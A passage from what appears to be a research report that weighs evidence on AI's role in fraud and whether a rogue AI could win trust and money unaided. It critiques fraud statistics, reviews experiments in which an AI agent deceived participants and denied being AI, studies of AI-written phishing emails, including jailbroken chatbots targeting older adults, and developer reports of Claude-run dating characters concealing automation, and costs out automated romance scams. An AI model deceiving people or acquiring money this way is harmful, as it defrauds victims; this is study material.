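The buyers earn more than six times as much on average, even though the tools did not increase their earnings. The whole gap comes from which operations chose to buy. Since selection alone can produce a larger gap than the one Chainalysis found, the finding is compatible with AI having a large effect, a small effect or no effect.

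Other figures in the same testimony suggest a selection effect. Burns Koven described scams that use phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, as 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective. These gaps probably arise because professional operations buy kits and accounts, while the comparison group includes a great many tiny scams that earn hardly anything. A website kit is unlikely to multiply a scam's income by 688 on its own. The figure for AI comes from the same method, so it needs the same caution.

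The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven noted that many scams buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain, so Chainalysis counts those scams in its baseline. If AI raises their revenue, it raises the baseline average and shrinks the measured difference.

Burns Koven concluded from the figures that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The transfer counts give some support to the first conclusion, if selection effects are ignored, but little to the second. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the scams with AI links and $133 for the others. This is only a rough check, because it divides a median by an average. The averages per operation suggest that transfers to the scams with AI links were smaller. If both groups ran for equally long,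 4.5 times the revenue from nine times as many transfers would mean that each transfer was half the size.

A more persuasive scam might get the same person to pay more often rather than pay more each time, so equal amounts per transfer do not rule out an effect on persuasion. To separate greater persuasion from wider reach, Chainalysis would need to know how many victims made the transfers and how many people each scam approached. Its data do not support the description in The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* of "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". Chainalysis compared different operations, and its transfer counts do not show what share of the people approached paid.

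AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* reported in June that scams using AI were 4.5 times more "profitable". The figure is for revenue, which is close to gross yield. Large scams also have to pay workers, vendors and money launderers, so the multiple for net yield may be smaller.

Blockchain payments are dated, so Chainalysis could run a better test on the same kind of data. It could measure how each operation's revenue changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change at similar operations that had not yet paid one. This would remove the effect of permanent differences between large and small scams, although an operation might still buy AI tools while it was expanding for other reasons.

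### Percentage rises and forecasts

Chainalysis also reported that impersonation scams grew by 1,400 percent in 2025, and some coverage tied this growth to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* describes it as growth in the volume of impersonation tactics. TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) describes it as growth in "AI-powered impersonation tactics", and its headline attributes the entire loss to AI-powered scams. *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a summary in an incident monitor hosted by the OECD, attributes the 1,400 percent surge and $14 billion in losses to the use of AI tools. The page labels the summary as AI-generated and not representative of the OECD's official views.

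Impersonation does not require AI. One of the main examples in the Chainalysis account is a fraud in which a gang sent mass text messages posing as the US road-toll service E-ZPass. According to Burns Koven, the gang used software called Lighthouse, which supplied hundreds of templates for fake websites. A template can copy the look of a toll company's website without AI.

The starting amount matters as much as the definition. A rise of 1,400 percent means growing to 15 times the original size. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that total cryptocurrency scam revenue rose by only 17 percent, from about $12 billion to $14 billion. If the 1,400 percent refers to money and every other type of scam stayed level, impersonation would have seen a serious increase, from roughly $0.14 billion, or about 1 percent of the total, to $2.1 billion.

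Even the 17 percent depends on when Chainalysis made its estimates. As the company finds more addresses that belonged to scams, it adds their past income to the totals for earlier years. The 2024 total was originally $9.9 billion, according to PYMNTS. The first estimate for 2025 is about 41 percent higher than that figure, but only 17 percent higher than the revised estimate for 2024. The often quoted $17 billion for 2025 is a projection of the total after the company finds more addresses. Such revisions can be large. In Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year.

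The same questions apply to percentages from companies that sell identity checks. Suppose one of them catches deepfakes in 2 out of every 10,000 checks one year and in 22 the next. It can truthfully report a rise of 1,000 percent, although about 99.8 percent of its checks still find no deepfake. The rise might reflect more deepfakes, but it could also come from a better detector, new clients in a riskier industry or one persistent gang. The company's clients are not a representative sample of all businesses, and a deepfake that it catches causes no loss at that check.

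These companies have a commercial interest in the threat appearing large. Chainalysis sells tracing software to banks, businesses and governments, and Burns Koven urged Congress to promote technologies for preventing scams and recovering the money. Its data may still be accurate, and few others can observe these payments on such a scale, but its commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the amounts and methods it publishes than on its explanations of them.

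Long-range forecasts of "AI fraud" add another problem, because they can be made from a starting amount and a growth rate that aren't specific to AI. Total losses reported to IC3 grew by 26 percent in 2025, and three more years at that rate would bring them to about $42 billion in 2028. This calculation uses no information about AI, and calling the result a forecast of AI-enabled fraud wouldn't change that. A useful forecast would state how much of the starting amount came from frauds that used AI, and how the forecaster knew.

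### Fraud totals before and after generative AI

If AI had transformed fraud, we might expect total losses to have grown faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. IC3's annual totals cover the years before and after.

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the previous year | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
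| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

Reported fraud losses grew faster in percentage terms before generative AI spread than they have since, but the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Someone could therefore argue for or against an AI-caused surge by choosing which measure to cite. Reported fraud was already growing very quickly before criminals had access to ChatGPT.

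Losses by crime type differ from what the best-known deepfake cases would suggest. Losses to business email compromise rose by only about 3 percent in two years, from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, even as tools for imitating executives became cheap. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for less than 1 percent of those losses. Investment fraud losses rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025. Investment fraud has the largest AI share in the earlier table, but the FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, and the growth of those groups could explain much of the increase.

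Worldwide estimates show less growth. According to Burns Koven, scams received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the five years to 2025, including two years before language models were in wide use. The 2025 total was at least $14 billion. Chainalysis has had longer to find the scams of earlier years, so the true rise is probably somewhat larger. Still, judging by these figures, AI does not appear to have multiplied scam revenue.

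AI could still have had a large effect, because banks and police also changed what they did, and losses to business email compromise might have fallen without AI. Totals also depend on who files a complaint. IC3 received 27 percent more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, but the losses were five times as large, so most of the growth came from larger losses per complaint. Criminals may have become better at taking large sums, or more of the people who had lost large sums may have learned where to report them.

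Comparing fraud trends in countries such as the US, the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong gives only limited evidence of how much fraud is due to AI. Criminals can use the same AI tools against victims in all four, so differences between the trends would have to come largely from other factors, such as bank rules, policing, payment habits or how each government counts fraud. If losses fell in one country while the tools improved, that would show that other influences can outweigh AI. It would not show what losses there would have been without AI, and attribution requires that number.

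A trend in losses is therefore weak evidence for the first premise and almost no evidence for the premises about what an AI could do alone. The same doubling in losses could happen because a program ran whole frauds or because human fraudsters used it to translate their messages faster.

### Data that would settle attribution

The cheapest way to improve the estimate would be to audit the FBI's AI label. Investigators could draw one random sample of complaints that refer to AI and another of complaints that do not, then collect the messages, recordings and account records behind each complaint. They could use the samples to estimate the two unknown shares in the formula above. The unlabelled sample matters most, because an error of 1 percentage point in its share changes the total by about $200 million. Text would remain difficult to classify, because investigators can seldom tell from a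 finished message whether a model wrote it, so they would need evidence from the sender's side.

IC3 could also improve its complaint form by asking what made the victim suspect AI and whether a recording exists. It could record separately whether AI was the supposed investment or a tool used in the deception, so that fake AI trading funds are no longer counted together with cloned voices.

To measure AI's effect on fraud, researchers need records from inside scam operations, including records of failed attempts. Seized computers could show when an operation adopted an AI tool, how many people it approached before and after, how many of them paid, and how much. If some teams in the same organisation received the tool months before others, researchers could compare the teams over the same period, which would remove much of the selection bias that undermines the Chainalysis comparison. AI companies'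 logs could also show what known fraudsters asked a model to do.

To help show whether an AI could acquire resources on its own, the records would also have to include who or what performed each step. Insiders' accounts of AI use can provide some of that detail, but the FBI's label and a payment to an AI vendor cannot.

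## Experiments on whether AI can win trust and money

In a controlled experiment, researchers know whether a person or an AI wrote each message, so they can isolate the AI's contribution. The results bear mainly on the second premise, that AI can itself win the trust that leads people to pay.

### A week of conversation on WhatsApp

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could build the kind of trust that romance-baiting scams exploit. For seven days, 22 participants each texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in February 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

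Afterwards, participants rated their trust in both partners on questionnaires with statements such as "I felt comfortable sharing personal details". They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally on average, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 1,000. The result was clearest for emotional trust. It was weaker for reliability (whether the partner would keep a promise), and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Forty-six percent of participants (about 10 people) installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18 percent (about 4) installed the human's.

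Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but the two percentages they report are not enough to confirm this. Each participant received both requests, so only those who agreed to exactly one showed a preference. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. If all four also installed the AI's, six people favoured the AI and nobody favoured the human, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split was ten to four, and the figure rises to about 18 percent.

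Thirty-two people enrolled in the main study, and ten withdrew before the end. The researchers attribute the withdrawals to a lack of time or interest and report no harm to anyone. Every participant had both partners, so the withdrawals don't obviously favour either one. But a real fraudster would also lose targets who lost interest and stopped replying. If none of the ten would have installed anything, the AI's success rate among everyone who enrolled was about 31 percent.

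In this experiment, the AI outperformed beginners rather than professional scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers would probably have done better.

The human and the AI also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app, while the AI suggested a productivity app. Two days earlier, the AI's persona had claimed that it helped a friend improve that app. People may be more willing to help with a friend's project than to try a game, whoever asks. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have removed this problem.

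Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably raised trust in both. A participant who installed an app may have been trusting the university as well as the partner. Participants had also agreed to chat every day for a small payment, whereas real scammers first have to get a stranger to answer. And the app was free, so a participant could install it without trusting the partner much.

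Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". More contact may have produced more trust, or people may have written more to the partner they already liked. Which came first matters little for what an AI could do alone, because an AI that can make small talk indefinitely would have the same advantage in a real fraud.

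Some participants had doubts during the week. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained clues that participants could use once they had a reason to look. The agent could pass as human to people who weren't expecting an AI, as fraud victims usually aren't, but it might have failed if they had been warned.

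### What people built into the agent

The researchers wrote software that broke up and delayed the model's WhatsApp messages, because instant replies in long, polished paragraphs would have revealed that it was a chatbot. The software also restarted the chat after long silences, since the model would never have started a conversation on its own, and summarised each day so that the agent could remember it. The researchers gave the agent a life story and a plan for each day, based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. On the fourth day, for example, it pretended to be ill to gain sympathy.

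People also recruited the participants, reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress and told the agent to deny being an AI. The model carried on the conversations for a week, and no person wrote or selected its replies. That is much more than the software is known to have done in the Arup theft, where it only supplied faces and voices. A rogue AI would also have to produce the plan, the persona and the surrounding software. Much of that is writing and programming, which language models can do, but this experiment did not test whether one would do it unaided.

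How much the result should change an estimate depends on the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that an AI can keep up a trusting relationship for a week without a person choosing its words. A result like this might have had an 80 percent chance of appearing if that were true, and perhaps a 5 percent chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 16, which would raise a 20 percent credence to 80 percent. Another hypothesis is that an AI can talk people out of their savings unaided. The result might have had an 80 percent chance of appearing if that were true and a 50 percent chance if it were false, since plenty of people will install a free app for someone to whom they would never send money. The ratio is then 1.6, which would raise a 20 percent credence to only about 29 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the first ratio would still be larger than the second under most reasonable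 changes to them.

### Donations to a charity

A fundraising experiment is the closest researchers have come to measuring whether AI can obtain money through conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The British firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

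The researchers recruited 2,888 people online. Of these, 1,528 discussed Save the Children by text with the AI and 1,019 with a canvasser. The remaining 341, the control group, chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a program. After about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity.

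People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was thus more than three times as large, though this multiple is imprecise because the 95 percent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a narrower interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so there is little doubt that the AI raised more. It persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

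This is much stronger evidence that an AI can outperform skilled people than the WhatsApp study was. The sample was more than a hundred times as large, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, the people the AI competed against did this kind of work for a living, and the study measured actual payments. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) adds some support, finding that language models outperformed human writers at writing requests for donations.

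The payments still differed greatly from those in a fraud. Participants gave up part of a bonus the study had just given them, and could lose at most £1. They had chosen to take part, and the money went to a well-known charity through a channel the researchers controlled. The researchers instructed the AI to share facts about what a donation achieves, so it didn't need to invent an emergency or an investment. It also didn't have to find donors, pass an identity check or keep the proceeds.

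When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. This matters mainly for schemes that need the victim to keep paying, rather than frauds that collect their money during the conversation. But a scammer would normally stay in touch with the victim, which the researchers did not do.

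### Why the AI was more persuasive

The same paper reports three experiments on political opinions that may help explain the advantage. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had prepared for about eight hours.

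The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems match the debaters' approximate length and response time. These systems lost their advantage and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Participants were also poor at telling when a partner's claims were false.

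That last result would help a fraudster, but the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found depends on speed, which could be a problem. An AI pretending to be a person cannot send 300 words in under a second without giving itself away. It would avoid this problem by posing as a company's automated assistant.

Gressel and colleagues' agent wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them, yet participants trusted it more than the human partners. Its advantage must have come from something other than long or fast replies, perhaps the constant attention that participants described. The two studies suggest that language models can persuade people in more than one way, but Gressel and colleagues' evidence comes from only 22 people.

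Hackenburg and colleagues also studied only text. People might do better in speech or face to face, where most canvassing and many frauds take place. The canvassers could not paste in prepared answers and had to type every message during the conversation, which would have slowed them further.

### Phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to get its recipient to open a link or hand over information, often as the first step in a larger fraud. Spear phishing uses a message written for one person. Because researchers can count clicks automatically, experiments on phishing have been larger than those on other kinds of AI deception, and they began earlier.

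*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that people using an established set of persuasion rules wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Between 69 and 79 percent of recipients clicked on a link in the emails people designed with these rules, compared with 30 to 44 percent for GPT-4's emails and 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing emails, which served as the control.

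A year later, the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 101 people, recruited mainly through universities and divided into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write them an email.

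| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control (an ordinary phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent. The AI may therefore have been a good deal better or worse than the experts. The experts also sent their whole group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI tailored its emails to each recipient. The study shows that tailored AI emails could match one well-chosen human email sent to everybody, but it did not compare the AI with an expert who researched each target.

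Participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and had told the researchers what they studied or worked on, which probably made them more likely to click. The click rates also came from an older model. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) repeated them in a journal in June 2026, so a reader could mistake them for results from current systems.

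A far larger test suggests that skilled people can still have an advantage. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients, whether a person or a language model had written them. Emails personalised by language models got clicks from 10.0 percent, and those personalised by people got clicks from 24.2 percent.

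The models in this study had less information to work with than in the 2024 study, starting from an email address and reading no more than five web pages about each person. They were also openly available models run on the researchers' own machines, from families such as Llama and DeepSeek, and the researchers did not try to find the best performer. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on what AI can do. Still, the click rate for personalised AI emails was less than a fifth of the rate in the 2024 study, which shows how much the setting matters.

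Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about three cents per email. At that price, an AI could get more clicks than a skilled person by writing to more people, even if each message were less persuasive. But the experiment does not show how many of those clicks would lead to a payment.

### Older adults

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three emails. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link.

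The researchers used 2025 versions of chatbots from five companies. Meta's models got eight of the 12 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got three from 83, and Claude got one from 22. Emails from DeepSeek and GPT models got none. With so few clicks, these differences are only weak evidence of which model is the most persuasive.

The 12 people Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" only opened a link and saw a page explaining the study. They did not enter a password or send money. The study had no group that received emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more effective. The 11 percent is also not evidence that older people are harder to fool than the university volunteers of 2024, because the emails were different and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

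### Telling cloned voices and faces from real ones

Unlike the experiments above, in which the AI chose the words, studies of voice clones test only whether the imitation is convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and played recordings to 604 listeners.

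About half of the listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80 percent of the time. They rarely mistook two real people with similar voices for the same person. The other listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

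Listeners in the second task knew that some of the voices were fake, so their performance is less useful in daily life than it sounds. If one in every 1,000 calls to a family used a cloned voice, a person with the same accuracy would have a 61 percent chance of spotting it, but would also wrongly suspect about 326 of the 999 real callers. With that many false alarms, most people would stop listening for fakes.

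The recordings lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners did better with longer recordings and with unscripted speech, so a clone might be easier to detect in a long conversation. A parent who knows their child's voice might also do better than these listeners, who did not know the speakers. But a frightened parent on a poor phone line is listening in worse conditions than a paid volunteer who is concentrating on the sound.

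Barrington and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Mai, Müller, Warren and their colleagues in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was real 70 to 80 percent of the time. Those experiments used older or less capable cloning methods, which fits the view that clones have become harder to detect, although the tests also differed in other ways. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in September 2025, found that under some conditions listeners could not reliably tell AI voices from real ones, and that they tended to label clones as human.

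Short training may not help people identify fake speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 experiment, it changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

According to research that Barrington and colleagues review, people do no better than chance at telling real faces from AI-generated ones in still portraits. With videos of people talking, some studies found accuracy only slightly above chance, while Groh and colleagues found that people judged political speeches correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Viewers often know how a famous politician talks, so they may be less accurate with videos of less familiar people.

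All of this evidence is about the targets of fraud. It shows that a voice or a face is no longer good proof of identity, which would help a human criminal and a rogue AI equally.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Headlines about these studies often say that AI "fooled" or "scammed" people. That can mean that people didn't notice the AI, said they trusted it, complied with a request that cost them no money, or sent it their savings. Researchers have measured the first three outcomes but not the fourth.

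| Outcome | What experiments have measured | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice AI | Listeners missed about 39% of voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | Short recordings of strangers |
| Reporting trust | Participants trusted an AI more than a human partner after a week (Gressel and colleagues) | 22 people and inexperienced human partners |
| Complying with a free request | 46% installed an app (Gressel and colleagues); 10% clicked on a personalised email (Czybik and colleagues) | Compliance cost nothing |
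| Sending one's savings | No measurement in any of these experiments | Ethical rules prevent a direct test |

The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment fall between the last two rows. Participants gave up real money, but the amount was tiny and came from the study. Giving 50 pence of a bonus to a children's charity does not show that a person would move their pension into a stranger's trading platform.

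Success in one row does not guarantee success in the next. One of the older adults who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently tried to pay a real scammer, but his bank declined the transaction. Conversely, someone may know that she is talking to an AI and pay anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An AI could therefore take money without passing as human, for example by posing as a bank's chatbot.

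An experiment could come closer to real fraud than these have, although no ethics board would let researchers take participants' savings. Researchers could give participants a larger sum, such as £100, make clear that it is theirs to keep, and have an AI or an experienced salesperson spend several weeks trying to persuade them to put it into a fictitious investment. The researchers would return any losses at the end. If the AI still did better than the salesperson as the sum increased, that would be much better evidence for the second premise than experiments with a free app or a £1 donation.

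## Which jobs in a scam organisation AI does and which people still do

Winning someone's trust in conversation is one job among many in a large fraud. The division of labour is best documented for romance-baiting scams, because between 2022 and 2025 Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the WhatsApp experiment, interviewed 145 people who had worked in them. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

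### A romance-baiting operation as a business

Many of these operations work from secure compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A compound supplies offices, food and beds to several scam companies, and its managers arrange protection from local authorities. The companies have personnel departments, training courses and quotas. Workers are threatened with violence if they miss a quota and kept in debt by inflated charges for everyday things.

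The fraud starts with workers contacting large numbers of people, either by pretending to have messaged a wrong number or through fake dating profiles. They ask about each person's job, family and experience of investing, and the team uses the answers to decide whom to pursue. Workers soon drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps raising doubts.

The worker then spends weeks or months building the victim's trust. They play a wealthy, attractive character from a playbook, message the victim every day and gradually mention success with investments. One trafficking survivor played a businesswoman in the beauty industry, a field chosen because most men would not ask for details about it.

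In the extraction stage, the victim joins a fake trading platform that shows early gains and often pays out a little real money. The scammers press for larger investments, then block withdrawals with invented fees and account freezes. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Low-level workers handle outreach and trust-building, then pass the victim to someone senior. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described these systematic hand-offs. One worker, who had kept victims interested for weeks before another team took over the account, told the researchers, "I do not know how they cheat the money".

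Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 of its roughly 300 people (87 percent) worked on outreach and trust-building. The other 40 or so (13 percent) handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems.

The paper's abstract presents the 87 percent as a share of "scam labor" in general, but the staffing data come from this one division. Compounds range from purpose-built complexes to converted casinos and apartment blocks, so the share elsewhere could be quite different. The figure also measures headcount, not how much each job contributes to the money the organisation keeps.

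### How scam workers use AI

In late 2024, the researchers began asking interviewees about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers copied text into it and pasted the results back into their chats. At least three-quarters of the interviewees described using it to polish the tone of a message, translate, or draft a reply from the conversation so far. One worker said he did not speak a word of English and relied on ChatGPT for everything.

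Face-swapping was equally common. When victims asked for a video call to check that their new friend was real, workers made a short call using software that changed their faces. This let several workers share one character. A person still sat in front of the camera and did the talking.

Fewer than 35 percent of the interviewees described steps towards automation. Some companies used a language model to vary their opening messages, and managers shared instructions that had worked well. Others ran pilots in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. One insider said that bots sent the greetings and people took over when someone replied.

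Gressel and colleagues received no reports of a scam that AI ran from start to finish, or even of one in which it handled all the trust-building. This is some evidence against the premise that an AI could do the jobs people now do, because the syndicates employ AI specialists and want to cut costs, and so would have had reason to use a system that could do everything.

But the interviews might have missed such a system. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and networks of trafficking survivors. If three programmers ran a fraud from an apartment without captive workers, there would be no trafficking survivors to interview. The interviews also ended in 2025, and language models have improved a lot since.

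### Trafficked labour and the price of a model

Insiders said cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access, which would let their own software use a model. Gressel and colleagues do not report either cost, but a rough calculation shows how the two might compare at later prices.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. Before each reply, a romance-baiting AI agent has to reread its character's life story, its plan and the recent chat. Suppose it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 60. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, in line with small commercial models sold since late 2025, the reply costs about half a cent. The agent could replace a worker who sends 500 messages a day for about $2.65 a day, or about $13 with a model five times as expensive.

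A compound has to feed, house and guard each worker, and pay for recruitment and for protection from the authorities. It seems unlikely to do all this for $2.65 a day, but whether it could for $13 is less clear. Captive workers can also bring in money that a program can't, as when one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. The insiders may therefore have been right about the prices they faced, but trafficked labour has probably lost some or all of its advantage for written conversation.

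If syndicates held back from automation only because forced labour was cheap, their choice is weak evidence of what the software could have done. Whether forced labour costs less than automation hardly matters for a rogue AI, because it has no captive workers to use instead.

### What AI developers have found

The companies that make language models can also see what scammers type into them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to their existing methods of fraud, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. According to WPTV, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, said the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in the cases it disrupted.

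One scam network invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. Scammers had written all the messages and translated them from Chinese in a single block. A centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, including schedules, desk and dormitory assignments, and financial accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims, create images of forged passports and legal notices, and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts. Although the network used AI throughout its business in the first half of 2026, it still appeared to rely on coerced workers.

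Some specialist services also offer these models to scammers. Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Users could ask it for a compliment to send to a victim, but they still chose the victim and ran the fraud themselves.

Two cases from 2026 went further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the first "Date Bait", a scam from Cambodia aimed at young Indonesian men. Paid advertisements for a fake dating service led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, automated software and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A human "mentor" then took over, demanded larger and larger payments for a series of "tasks", and ended with a charge the scammers called the "kill". ChatGPT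 compiled daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim.

OpenAI estimates that the Date Bait operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest that it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. AI had taken over part of the work that low-level staff do in a scam compound, but a person still got the money from victims, using AI to write and translate.

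Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most automated case. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, with no person choosing the replies. The studio advertised the service as fully human and instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of the characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people.

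The studio still hired people. About one profile in four belonged to a gig worker, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. Another AI model suggested three replies for each of the worker's chats, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid these workers for each message, call and follow.

At the prices assumed above, the 2.36 million messages would have cost about $12,500 to $62,500, or 50 cents to $2.50 per user. The studio may have paid less, since it bought access through unauthorised resellers. It evidently found AI worth using for most of the conversation, although it was comparing AI with paid gig workers rather than trafficked ones.

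The dating apps made money differently from romance-baiting scams. Users spent in-app coins to keep chatting, so the studio earned money from the conversations and did not need to persuade anyone to hand over their savings. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can hold deceptive conversations on a large scale, but weak evidence that it can get large sums out of victims.

Developers' reports are incomplete too. OpenAI and Anthropic choose notable cases to report, and they see only what happens on their own models, so a syndicate that runs an openly available model on its own computers would not appear in their data. The companies also learn little about what happens to the money after a victim pays.

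### Why extraction stays with senior people

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff handle extraction, rather than junior workers or software, because the scammer has to improvise, judge the victim's mood and answer objections immediately, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The same staff also run the fake platform, fabricate its transactions and manage the laundering.

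Only the need to improvise is directly about skill. If language models handle an anxious investor badly, a rogue AI would have the same difficulty. The experiments on trust can't settle whether models do handle such investors badly, because none involved asking anyone for a large sum.

An AI's mistakes matter more to a syndicate than they would to an AI working for itself. Suppose a senior scammer persuades half of prepared victims to pay $50,000 each, and an AI persuades 30 percent. Using the AI would lose the syndicate an average of $10,000 per victim, far more than it would save on the senior scammer's time. The syndicate would therefore keep the person in the job even though the AI could do it fairly well. A rogue AI would have no better scammer to use, and the money it made at a 30 percent success rate might be enough for its purposes.

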